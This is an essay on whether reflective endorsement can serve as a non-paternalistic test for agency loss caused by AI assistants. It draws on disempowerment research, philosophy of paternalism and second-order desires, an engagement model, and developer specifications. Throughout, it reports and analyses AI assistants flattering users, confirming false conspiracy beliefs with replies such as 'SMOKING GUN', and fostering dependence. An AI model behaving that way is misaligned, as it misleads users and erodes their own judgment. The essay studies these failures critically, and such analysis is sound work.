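# Reflective endorsement as a non-paternalistic test for AI-induced agency loss

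## Agency loss that users ask for and approve of

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that answer questions and write text in ordinary conversation. According to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. Much of this use is practical, especially coding, but people also ask about their relationships, their health and what to do with their lives. An answer can please the person who asked and break no safety rule, yet still leave them with false beliefs or a smaller role in their own decisions.

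One proposal for telling such cases from ordinary good advice is to rely on the affected person's own judgment. *Reflective endorsement* is a person's approval of an influence, habit or change after considering it with adequate information and time. The *endorsement test* is the rule that an AI influence is acceptable if the affected person endorses or would endorse it on reflection. Its supporters hope it can protect people without anyone else deciding what is good for them.

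### Influence that safety rules do not cover

Most rules that developers set for their systems concern harmful output. The list that Laukkonen and colleagues compile from company frameworks and draft regulations includes help with biological and nuclear weapons, instructions for violence, malware, discrimination, leaks of personal information and fraud. Developers usually respond with refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, and with classifiers, separate programs that compare text with known categories of harm. Neither applies when a woman asks whether her boyfriend was rude at dinner and the assistant says he was, as a friend might have done.

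Two entries on the list, misinformation and manipulation, come closer. Laukkonen and colleagues count subliminal influence, deceptive persuasion and the exploitation of vulnerabilities as manipulation. A system does these things to people who have not asked for them. Anthropic found a different pattern in a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI model it develops. People sought the influence out, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and usually accepted the answer with little resistance.

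Repetition also matters, because one verdict on one dinner does little and any damage tends to come with the fiftieth or hundredth. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may therefore miss what builds up over time. A reviewer who read the messages one by one could reasonably approve them all.

Ordinary training does not reliably correct the problem either. Developers commonly train assistants on human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. But as Laukkonen and colleagues point out, people may prefer flattery to truth, or a fast answer to real understanding. A model that tends to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy is called sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that sycophantic advice made people with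 a personal conflict less willing to repair it, though they trusted the model more and were more likely to come back to it. One possible reason, from an exploratory analysis, is that the sycophantic answers mentioned the other party and their point of view significantly less often.

Anthropic considers reducing flattery necessary but not sufficient, because users also hand over their judgment voluntarily. An assistant could be blunt, accurate and fair to everyone concerned and still end up making most of a user's decisions.

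### What the person loses

*Agency loss* is a reduction in how far a person's beliefs, value judgments and actions are accurate or their own. The definition rests on work by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, the paper behind Anthropic's findings, who call the condition *situational disempowerment*. They separate it from a person's circumstances. A prisoner has fewer options than a millionaire, yet either of them may understand their position or be deceived about it, and either may act from their own values or from someone else's. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that:

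1. what they believe about reality is inaccurate;
2. their value judgments are inauthentic, that is, out of keeping with values they really hold;
3. their actions, or actions that others take on their behalf, are misaligned with those values.

An interaction with an assistant disempowers someone to the extent that it moves them along any of these three axes. Sharma and colleagues illustrate them with a person who must decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. On the first axis, the assistant might lead her to think that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. On the second, she has the facts right, but the conversation pushes her, without her noticing, to rank economic need above conservation, which is not how she ranks them. On the third, her facts and ranking are sound, but she is short of time and has the assistant draft her public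 comment, which does not state her position.

The authors use "values" to mean deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, rather than momentary preferences, and they hold that each person has to discover these principles for themselves. They use "agency" in a narrower sense than in "agency loss", to mean acting effectively in the world. A person can act effectively in the service of values that manipulation instilled, and the wider sense of agency loss includes that case.

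According to Sharma and colleagues, losing a skill disempowers someone only when the skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what matters, or acting on it. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but has not been disempowered. Children defer to parents, patients defer to doctors, and some adults enter relationships in which they willingly cede authority. Whether such deference is disempowering depends on whether it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or misaligned actions. People can also be disempowered without losing a skill. The resident in the forest example is still fully able to write a public comment, but the one sent under her name misrepresents her.

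Without these exclusions, the definition would count much of modern life as disempowering, since nearly every useful technology changes behaviour and makes some skill redundant. But the exclusions also make the definition harder to apply, because an observer has to know what the person values to judge the second and third axes, and a transcript seldom shows this. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation is of a kind that could disempower. They compare this to the potential in a doctor's relationship with a patient, which is always there because the doctor controls access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their own illness. It becomes actual disempowerment only if the doctor fails to act in what the patient considers to be their best interest. Severe potential of any one form appeared in fewer than one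 in a thousand conversations, and users tended to rate conversations with moderate or severe potential higher than average.

### Three invented cases

Maya, Tomas and Irene are invented. Each follows a pattern that Sharma and colleagues found in real conversations.

**Maya (validation).** Every evening Maya describes something her partner has said or done and asks an assistant whether he was in the wrong. The assistant firmly tells her that he was, that his behaviour is manipulative and that she deserves better. It never asks what she wants from the relationship or how he might describe the same evening. After some months she leaves him and says she is glad. In the real conversations of this type, which ran from 15 to more than 200 exchanges, the assistant labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them.

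Maya's possible loss lies mainly on the second axis, because verdicts she did not reach herself have replaced her own view of what a relationship should be able to withstand. The first axis may also apply, since the assistant knew her partner only through her complaints. He may have treated her badly, in which case leaving was a sound decision, but it would still be fair to ask how much of that decision was her own.

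**Tomas (dependence).** Tomas has an assistant write all his difficult messages, such as those to his sister about their father's care, to his manager, and to a friend he has let down. He used to edit the drafts. Now he sends them unedited, and when he tries to write one alone, he cannot. He too is glad, and says his relationships are calmer. Some of the users Sharma and colleagues describe went further, returning 50 or 100 times in one conversation for exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending.

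This is the hardest of the three cases to classify. If the messages convey what Tomas means, he is like the navigator with GPS. But struggling for words may have been how he used to find out what he thought of his sister's request. If so, the skill was part of how he judged and acted by his values, and losing it counts as agency loss. His chat history would probably not show which is true.

**Irene (belief change).** Irene suspects that her colleagues leave her out of meetings on purpose, and the assistant confirms it. When she mentions a late reply, a closed door and a changed password, the assistant treats each as further proof, until she wrongly believes that her colleagues are plotting to have her dismissed. Irene is glad too, because she feels that she finally sees what is going on. In the real conversations, the assistant gave replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and treated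 workplace interactions and coincidences of timing as evidence of a conspiracy.

Here the loss is clearly on the first axis. It need not affect the other two in any obvious way. Sharma and colleagues note that a person can judge and act entirely by her own values while having badly distorted beliefs about the world.

### Paternalism and theories of flourishing

Suppose that the developer changes the assistant so that it stops giving Maya verdicts and suggests every evening that she talk to her partner. She might well object that nobody asked the company to look after her love life. Her objection is to *paternalism*: interfering with or steering people without their consent, for their own good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting something if

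1. it interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does it without Y's consent;
3. X does it only because X believes that it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

Dworkin has doubts about how to apply each condition, and they also arise in Maya's case. For the first, he imagines a father who distrusts a child's financial sense and leaves the money to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has interfered with. Maya likewise has no claim to a verdict and can open a rival app, so a plain refusal may not qualify as interference. Lying to her would qualify, as would withholding information she has a right to. The second condition requires acting without consent, which differs from acting against a refusal because the person may not know that anything is happening. An assistant that quietly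 steered Maya towards reconciliation would meet this condition. The third condition is awkward to apply when motives are mixed. A developer that made the change partly for fear of lawsuits would not meet it, because of the word "only", though Maya would notice no difference.

Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* widens the second condition to include acting contrary to a person's values, preferences or desires, or with indifference to them. Under this version, a developer that obtained Maya's agreement through its terms of service but never considered what she cares about could still be acting paternalistically.

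In Dworkin's terminology, a weak paternalist interferes only with means that are likely to defeat the person's own ends, while a strong paternalist is prepared to overrule the ends themselves. Correcting Irene about her colleagues would be weak paternalism, if giving someone accurate information is interference at all. Steering Maya towards reconciliation because couples ought to stay together would be strong paternalism. Ben-Moshe similarly distinguishes judging people mistaken by a standard within their own outlook, which includes their "true" or "ideal" self, from judging them by a wholly external standard, and he calls both paternalism. Nudges are small changes in how options appear, such as putting healthy food at eye level. They aim at the good as the person herself sees it, yet their own advocates call the policy libertarian paternalism. An intervention can therefore be paternalistic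 even when it appeals to the person's own goals.

An external standard usually comes from a *theory of flourishing*, an account of what makes a life go well that does not depend on the person's agreement. Laukkonen and colleagues sort theories of well-being into four families. Hedonic theories define a good life by pleasure, satisfaction and the absence of suffering. Objective list theories define it by things that are good for a person whether or not they want them, such as close relationships, autonomy and understanding. Perfectionist theories define it by the exercise of virtues and human capacities. Conative theories define it by the satisfaction of desires, including the desires people wish they had, so they are closer to the person's own view than the other three.

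The families of theories disagree about the cases. On a hedonic theory, Tomas's calmer relationships count in favour of his arrangement, but a perfectionist would ask how it had affected his courage. Laukkonen and colleagues would combine the families instead of choosing one. They want users to authorise the goals that a system helps them pursue, and they warn that designing for flourishing can otherwise become paternalistic.

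Some people therefore want a test that needs neither paternalism nor a theory of flourishing. A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot adopt one theory without judging many of them by a standard they reject, and it has no obvious authority to overrule Maya about her own partner. Overruling users may also disempower them. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI risks this when it substitutes its own value judgments for the user's, however good the intentions behind it. Yet approval alone is too weak a standard, since Maya, Tomas and Irene all approve. Requiring approval on reflection might avoid both problems, and one developer already appeals to it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, counts reliance as acceptable when it is of a kind that a person "would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone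 who asks for a piece of code and does not want to learn to write it; the answer changes if that person has said that they want to improve. The test suits Tomas's case fairly well, because so much depends on what he wants from his messages. It suits Irene's less well, since her approval, however considered, has no bearing on whether her colleagues are plotting.

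## What the endorsement test asks

Under the endorsement test, an influence is acceptable if person P, at time T and under conditions C, endorses object O. Applying the test requires specifying these four variables and what counts as endorsement. Endorsement may mean approval that the person has actually given or approval that they would give. It may also require a definite yes, or only that the person has no regrets.

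Tomas, who has an assistant write all his difficult messages, passes or fails the test depending on these choices. Suppose that when he started, he wanted help with wording and would have been dismayed to learn that he would soon be unable to write to his sister without help. He never decided to stop editing the drafts, but he edited a little less each month until he stopped completely. Today he enjoys the calm and has not thought much about what else has changed.

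### Whose approval, and when

Everyone agrees that P is the affected person, but months of influence can change that person. Tomas would once have refused the arrangement but is now glad of it.

The assistant had no part in forming the earlier self's opinion, but that self is judging a life he has not tried. Giving earlier selves a general veto would also rule out many changes that people are right to welcome. Many contented parents, for example, would have rejected parenthood at twenty. The later self knows what the arrangement is like, but the assistant helped make him someone who approves of it. A cautious version of the test could require both selves to agree, and a mathematical version could give each self its own preferences and look for a rule to choose between them.

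It matters when Tomas is asked, even if he stays the same. Just after sending a message to his sister, he feels relief. A week later she thanks him for a sentence he does not remember, and he feels uneasy. After their father has died, Tomas may wish he had written the letters about his father's care himself. Later judgments draw on more evidence, but a judgment made ten years later is too late to protect him.

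### Conditions, and approval that nobody has given

Reflective endorsement by definition requires adequate information and time, and someone has to decide what is adequate. Tomas approves of the arrangement when he thinks about it for a minute between meetings. He might not approve if he spent a free afternoon comparing his old letters with the new ones, or if he knew how well he could have written with an assistant that only commented on his drafts. Each addition to C makes the judgment better informed but makes Tomas less likely ever to be in a position to make it.

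This is one reason to settle for hypothetical endorsement. Another is that people rarely form a considered opinion of how a program words their emails. Nobody has asked Tomas for one, so he has neither endorsed the arrangement nor rejected it. Counting his silence as failure would mean that almost everything an assistant does fails the test, while counting it as approval would let through any habit that someone has drifted into. Asking what Tomas *would* say avoids this problem, but the answer is a prediction, usually made by somebody else. Two developers could predict opposite answers and both sincerely claim to be deferring to him.

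### What the person approves of, and how strongly

A person may endorse a result, a process or a continuing relationship. Tomas approves of the result, which is that he and his sister no longer quarrel. He may be less happy with the process, because he gave up editing without choosing to. He could also be grateful for the help he has had but not want another ten years of it.

The result also depends on whether people are asked about single choices or the habit those choices form. Tomas might defend every message he has sent and still dislike the habit, just as someone can enjoy each evening of television and regret spending the year that way. A thumbs-up button under an answer records approval of that answer, not of the wider habit.

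How strongly the person must approve is a separate choice. Tomas passes if the test requires only an absence of regret, because he has none. But people cannot regret an influence they never discover, so well-hidden manipulation would also pass. So would Irene's false belief in a plot at work, for as long as she holds it. If the test required positive approval, undiscovered influences would no longer pass, but many harmless influences that people have no opinion about would fail too.

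Combining two selves, two kinds of endorsement, three objects and two standards gives 24 versions of the test, without counting differences in time or conditions. On the same facts, Tomas passes if the test requires only that his later self, asked today, has no regrets about the result, but fails if it requires that his earlier self, told what was coming, would have approved of the continuing relationship.

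### Proposals now in use

Developers and researchers specify the test differently, partly because they apply it at different moments. An assistant in the middle of a conversation has to predict whether the user will later approve. Researchers who study old conversations can look for regrets that people expressed. A user choosing between products can give actual approval, but only in advance.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the counterpart to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describes how OpenAI wants the models behind ChatGPT to behave. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI revised it on October 29, 2026, so that models can exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover while remaining faithful to human intent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the passages relevant to reflection. The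 table places the constitution and the Model Spec in the schema, along with two proposals from researchers.

| Proposal | Person and time | Conditions | Actual or hypothetical | Object | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution (Askell and colleagues) | The user, at no stated time | "On reflection" | Hypothetical | Reliance on the assistant | Endorsement |
| Consented guidance (Laukkonen and colleagues) | The user or a community, in advance | A real choice of systems, without opaque steering | Actual | The goals that the system serves | Authorisation |
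| Regret as a warning sign (Sharma and colleagues) | The later self, after acting | Hindsight | Actual where users express it | An action, such as sending a message | Regret counts against the influence |
| Model Spec (quoted by Mowshowitz) | The user, before acting | Relevant information and a chance to think | A prediction, then an actual decision | Usually a single request | The user's decision |

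### Anthropic's constitution

The constitution's example of someone who wants code written but doesn't want a lesson in writing it is an easy case. The request is good evidence of what the person would endorse, and a wrong guess does little damage. If they have said they want to improve, that statement replaces the guess. So a voiced preference takes priority over a predicted one, but Tomas has never voiced one.

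Askell and colleagues add a further exception for cases in which Claude can reasonably infer that engagement or dependence is not in the person's interest. Their example is someone who relies on Claude for emotional support. Claude can give this support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of it. Askell and colleagues do not mention anything the person in this example has said or wanted.

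A person's "interest" could mean whatever they would endorse on reflection, in which case Claude is making a sensible guess that most people would want more company than a chatbot. It could also mean something independent of their endorsement, in which case the exception relies on a small theory of flourishing.

The appeal to humanity's accumulated wisdom in Claude's constitution has the same ambiguity. The constitution asks Claude to look after people's long-term wellbeing without being too paternalistic or deciding for each person what a good life is. It suggests that Claude can do this by drawing on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. People often regard flattery, manipulation, encouraging isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive. They find paternalism and moralising disrespectful, and they recognise honesty, encouraging real connection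 and supporting someone's growth as signs of care.

This list can be read as evidence or as the standard itself. As evidence, it reflects what generations of people have learned about which friends they were glad to have had, so it is a reasonable starting point for an assistant that knows nothing about a new user. As the standard, it would look much like an objective list theory. The two readings give different answers about someone who has thought about it for years and still wants to confide only in Claude. This person's considered view outweighs the list if the list is evidence, but is mistaken if the list is the standard. The document's aim of not imposing a notion of the good favours reading the list as evidence, though the document also asks Claude to give weight to users' "long-term flourishing" and says that parts of it will probably prove unclear or even contradictory. The choice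 between the readings matters little in the emotional-support example, because the user can ignore a remark about friends.

Other instructions limit how far Claude may act on its guesses. It should not assume too much about what people "really" want, and it should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. It may voice concerns about a decision that concerns only the person's own life, but should then respect the decision. These instructions protect Tomas from an assistant that suddenly refuses, for his own good, to write to his sister. They do less to help the assistant notice that he has a problem. The aim that people should leave their conversations feeling better off does not help it notice, because Tomas always does feel better off.

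Anthropic calls the constitution a living document and has promised to keep an up-to-date version on its website. It does not appear to have announced a revision since January 2026, and the preface by Askell and colleagues on the site was almost unchanged in late November. The company also warns that its models do not always behave as it intends.

### Consented guidance and technocratic imposition

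Laukkonen and colleagues would rather have users decide in advance what kind of system they want. Some people may want one that does as it is told, and others should be able to pick one that supports their long-term development or holds them to an ethical standard. The researchers call it consented guidance when users authorise a system to help them act in line with their "higher-order goals", a phrase that recalls the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of wanting to have certain wants. In technocratic imposition, someone else defines those goals or enforces them on the users' behalf.

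The distinction depends on who chose the goal, and the assistant's behaviour may be the same either way. Two assistants might both decline to write Tomas's message and offer to comment on his draft instead. One does so because he picked that setting in January, when he wanted to become more direct with people, and the other because its developer believes that adults should write their own messages. Only the first is consented guidance, although Tomas might sometimes find both equally annoying.

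The test uses approval that people have actually given, so nobody has to predict it. This is a considerable advantage over the constitution's appeal to what a person "would" endorse. The test also does not require a system to satisfy every preference regardless of its merits, because a person can authorise an assistant to resist some of their own requests.

But the approval is limited. Most people never change a setting, so the developer in effect chooses for them. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves warn about systems that contain hidden normative beliefs, and a default is a likely place to find one. Authorising a goal also doesn't mean authorising every means to it. Tomas agreed to become more direct, but he might be startled if the assistant began pointing out each evasion in his messages to his manager.

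One evening he may be tired and ask for the finished message after all. If one request is enough to cancel his January choice, that choice was little more than a suggestion. If the assistant holds him to it, his earlier self overrules his later one, and his consent in January does not obviously settle whether it should. It would help if he had said in advance how binding he wanted the choice to be, but few people think to do that.

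Laukkonen and colleagues want communities as well as individuals to be able to decide which goals a system pursues. This makes sense for a school or religious congregation that shares an assistant. However, a member who disagrees with the group has an assistant whose goals other people chose. Those people may know her better than a distant company does, but she still has not authorised the goals.

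### Regret as a sign of bypassed values

Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment along three axes (beliefs, value judgments and actions), chosen because damage to any of them can lead people to do things they might later regret. They also found some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it, recognising the messages as inauthentic with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They count these cases as evidence of actual rather than potential disempowerment.

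When these users said "It wasn't me," they were complaining about authorship, and the complaint would be reasonable even if the message had worked. People regret many things they did freely and in full knowledge, simply because they turned out badly. If Tomas wrote his sister an honest letter and she stopped speaking to him, he might regret it bitterly, yet the letter would have been his own. "It wasn't me" suggests much more strongly than ordinary disappointment that the person's values had no part in the decision.

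The absence of regret is weaker evidence. Sharma and colleagues think that small distortions can compound until someone's circumstances no longer match what they value, possibly without the person realising it. They compare this to people who "lose themselves" for decades in a relationship. Such a person has no regrets to report. Sharma and colleagues do not include regret in their definition of disempowerment, so a person can be disempowered without ever minding it.

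Sharma and colleagues also leave open a more favourable reading of users' approval. Short-term ratings may be a poor guide, but high ratings of disempowering conversations could also reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If some people want to hand over certain decisions, and would still want to after careful thought, the endorsement test should allow it. Sharma and colleagues see potential for harm in deference, especially where it occurs without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

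### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI built the October 2026 revision of its Model Spec around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

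The OpenAI passages that Mowshowitz quotes come close to the endorsement test. OpenAI wants a model to consider both what the user seems to want now and how they might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. On reflection, a user might regret sending an angry email, or see that a choice that feels harder now better serves their deeper commitments. The model can raise such points and help the user think, but it must not act on a guess about where that thinking will lead as if the user had already chosen. OpenAI's reason is that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism or worse.

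Hypothetical endorsement therefore has a smaller role here than in the constitution. The model uses it to decide when to speak up, and then follows the user's actual decision. In Anthropic's coding example, Claude goes ahead because the person would presumably approve. The two approaches are still similar, because going ahead in that example means doing what the person asked for. Acting on predicted disapproval would mean overruling them, and Anthropic also wants Claude to respect the user's decision once it has voiced its concerns.

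OpenAI's approach suits a decision with a clear moment before it, such as sending an angry email that the user may later regret. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Tomas would be a difficult case. His messages are polite and no single one gives a model reason to pause, but he might come to regret the habit. The value of human agency is more relevant to him, and OpenAI has added defaults for supporting it. By Mowshowitz's account, users can explicitly override principles that OpenAI places at the user level, so Tomas could switch these defaults off if they rank there. That would leave the decision with him, even if he chose to go on as before.

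OpenAI has relied on a different standard for emotional dependence. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that, when GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default model, the company added emotional reliance to its list of safety risks and trained the model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT. Clinicians helped define "unhealthy attachment". This policy falls outside the schema because that definition doesn't consider whether the user endorses the attachment. The model would discourage someone who had reflected at length and wanted no other confidant just as it would someone who had never thought about it. This is reasonable to defend on the grounds that a person in distress may be badly placed to judge what they depend on, and that clinicians have seen how such attachments tend to develop. But that argument defends relying on expert judgment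 about what is healthy, which supporters of the endorsement test hoped to avoid.

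## Second-order preferences as the standard

Clinicians can decide which attachments to an assistant are unhealthy, but the attached person may have a view too. Someone who asks an assistant for reassurance all day may wish that she did not want it. Her wish is a *second-order preference*, a preference about which preferences to have or act on. A developer could use such preferences as the standard and accept an influence if it leaves people acting on preferences they want to act on, so that nobody else has to decide how much reassurance is too much.

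### Frankfurt's three addicts

Harry Frankfurt worked out the underlying idea in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will* (1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something. People have many of these at once, and Frankfurt uses "will" for the one that actually moves a person to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire.

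A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand it, but does not want to take the drug. A therapist might likewise want to feel the urge to use an AI assistant that her clients consult forty times a day. Frankfurt uses the term *second-order volition* for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. The standard must require second-order volitions, because otherwise the therapist's curiosity would count as approval of compulsive use.

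Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same physical addiction and all take the drug. A parallel case here is three people who each ask an assistant forty times a day whether some symptom is serious.

The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. It never does, and Frankfurt thinks he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. Similarly, an unwilling user who hates her habit of asking an app about her symptoms deletes it on Sunday and reinstalls it on Monday. The standard flags her case because she rejects the desire she acts on, so it requires no theory of how often a healthy person should ask about symptoms.

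Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive his craving if it faded. Similarly, a willing user who thinks that asking an AI forty questions a day is a sensible way to look after herself, and who would set a reminder if she began to forget, passes the reflective endorsement test. Frankfurt holds that the willing addict acts freely, but that his will is not free because he would take the drug whether or not he approved. The philosopher Scanlon describes the match between what this addict wants and what he wants to want as only a coincidence. A contented AI user who has never tried to stop may not know whether she could.

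Frankfurt's third addict is a *wanton*, his term for a creature with no second-order volitions. All animals and very young children are wantons, and adults can be wanton about some of what they do. A wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, but never considers whether to want it. The corresponding user compares subscription prices and carries a spare battery, but has never wondered whether she wants to be someone who checks. The standard can't be used to judge her habit because she has no second-order volition about it. People rarely form a view of such habits, so this gap is large.

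Second-order volitions also fall short of reflective endorsement because, as Frankfurt notes, people can form them capriciously and without serious thought. The willing user might have adopted her view of health in an afternoon. An endorsement test based on second-order preferences must also require that the person has considered them.

### Why engagement data cannot identify the unwilling user

The developer sees three accounts, each with forty questions a day. Many machine-learning systems infer what people prefer from what they choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this assumption to the economic idea of revealed preference. Under that assumption, all three users like the product equally.

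In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model how a company can fail its users even when it cares only about their welfare. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, while the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away. Their model concerns feeds of posts and videos, but it applies fairly easily to a series of exchanges with an assistant.

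Each user in the model consists of an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". After each item, with probability *p*, system 1 wants another and the user continues without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides. System 2's interest survives each item with probability *q*. While that interest lasts, items are worth *v* on average to system 2, and afterwards they are worth nothing to it. For each item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content and *q* its "span".

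A session therefore has two phases. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. System 1 then keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of these loses *W*. Adding the phases gives:

average length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, system 2 keeps the user away from the product. The table shows four versions of an assistant, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

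| Version | *q* | *p* | Average exchanges | Net value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As hard to put down as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

The two middle versions have the same average length, so a developer that tracks this figure would count both changes as equal improvements. If the developer kept making the assistant harder to put down, engagement would keep rising until the user got no net value from it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can vary only moreishness, engagement always peaks where the user's net value is zero. Slightly past that point the user quits, which would surprise a company that had seen engagement rise until then.

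Looking at the full distribution of session lengths would not solve the problem. In the model, *p* and *q* affect length in the same way, so swapping the 0.8 and the 0.75 in the third version lowers the net value from 2 to 0 without changing any session statistic. The worth of an item, *v*, does not affect length at all once the user has decided to visit.

The developer also can't simply aim for short sessions. In another of their examples, content that appeals more to system 1 is also worth more to system 2, as a funny lecture may be. Suppose that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*. The user is then best off at *p* = 0.5, with a net value of 6 instead of the original 5. A developer that maximised engagement would raise *p* to about 0.9, where the net value falls to zero.

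The direct remedy is to ask users how long they want to spend on the product. The gap between their answer and the time they do spend gives an estimate of *p*. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimising the gap for its own sake, because somebody who never opens the product has no gap. Surveys also produce far less data than observation. More detailed records of behaviour might help, but only with assumptions about how people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favouring simple explanations can't rule out the absurd explanation that people are acting to frustrate their own preferences.

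The model differs from Frankfurt's account in some ways that matter here. System 2 has preferences about items and time but none about what system 1 should want, so strictly it has no second-order preferences. Every user has a system 2, so the model can't represent Frankfurt's wanton. Unlike in formal models of addiction, past use doesn't change the user, so the model also can't represent a skill that fades. And Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. That is natural for potato chips, but it assumes an answer to the main philosophical objection to Frankfurt.

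### What gives a second-order preference its authority

Watson (1975) pointed out in *Free Agency* that a second-order volition is itself just a desire. If the unwilling user wants to ask about her rash, wants not to ask, and wants the desire not to ask to win, she has three desires instead of two, and nothing yet explains why the third should decide between the others. She might even be a wanton about her second-order volitions and not care which of them prevailed. Peeters makes a related complaint in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, that "hierarchy" is a normative as well as a descriptive notion.

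One response is that she can also want to have that second-order volition, but then the same question arises about the third-order desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt anticipated this regress and answered that a person can identify *decisively* with a first-order desire, and that such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. On this view, someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can properly say that no further question arises. Watson found this arbitrary, because refusing to go up another level ends the series without explaining why the desire at which it ends is more the person's own than any other.

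Frankfurt later tried to show that stopping the regress of higher-order desires need not be arbitrary. He compared it to checking a sum, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Someone could check a sum forever, but she has a reason to stop once she is confident that another check would give the same answer. The comparison helps against the regress but is less helpful in explaining the authority of higher-order desires, because a sum has a correct answer for the checking to find, and Frankfurt does not want to say that there is a correct thing to want.

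Frankfurt then turned to satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire if nothing in them inclines them to change how things stand. Satisfaction is the absence of a certain restlessness, not an additional desire, so the regress cannot start. But people can also stop being restless because they have given up. If the unwilling user tried for three years to stop asking about symptoms and then lost the will to try, she would be satisfied in this sense and would meet the standard. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* offers a partial defence by arguing that critics who look for normative foundations miss Frankfurt's aim of avoiding passivity in how people care about things. On that reading, he might say that her resignation is passive and so doesn't count. An assistant, or a researcher with a questionnaire, would still find it hard to tell resignation from contentment.

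Frankfurt also treated wholeheartedness, the absence of ambivalence, as an ideal. *In Defense of Ambivalence*, by Feldman and Hazlett, argues that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing. A new mother who relies on an assistant at three in the morning may both value the company and wish she wanted it less. It isn't obvious that she would be better off resolving this conflict, and a standard that required her to resolve it would be too demanding.

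Watson's own proposal replaces the ranking of desires with a distinction between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet but see no value in doing so, not even a little that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends they would say define a good and defensible life if they were calm and not deceiving themselves. These values, together with factual beliefs, produce judgments about what to do. A person acts unfreely when something other than these judgments moves them and they are unable to do what they judge best.

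Values have authority on this account because a person has no standpoint without them. Someone can reject one of her values, but only by appealing to others she keeps. Watson also thinks the account fits better with how people deliberate. They usually ask which action is worth taking, and rarely which of their desires they want to be moved by. If the unwilling user judges that forty questions a day are bad for her, her second-order volition that the other desire should win is a by-product of that judgment.

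This makes Watson's version more useful for an assistant, because people can answer "What matters to you here?" but are mostly puzzled by "Do you want to want this?" However, Watson admits that it is something of a fiction to credit most people with a worked-out conception of the good life. His cool moment without self-deception is also a set of ideal conditions, and somebody has to decide when they hold. According to the MIT notes, he later conceded that people can freely do what they do not value most. For example, a man might spend an evening discussing steam engines with an assistant and think he ought to have called his mother, even though he was under no compulsion. A test that flagged every gap between values and conduct would flag him despite his having acted freely.

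This dispute makes little practical difference for the unwilling user, because her volition and her values both count against the habit. It matters more when a user's volition and values conflict.

### When the second-order preference is the problem

Daniel, another invented user, has severe dyslexia. His father taught him that people who need help are weak. An assistant now reads his post aloud and corrects his job applications, and for the first time he is getting interviews. He wants this help every day, but he despises himself for wanting it and would much rather be a man who did without it.

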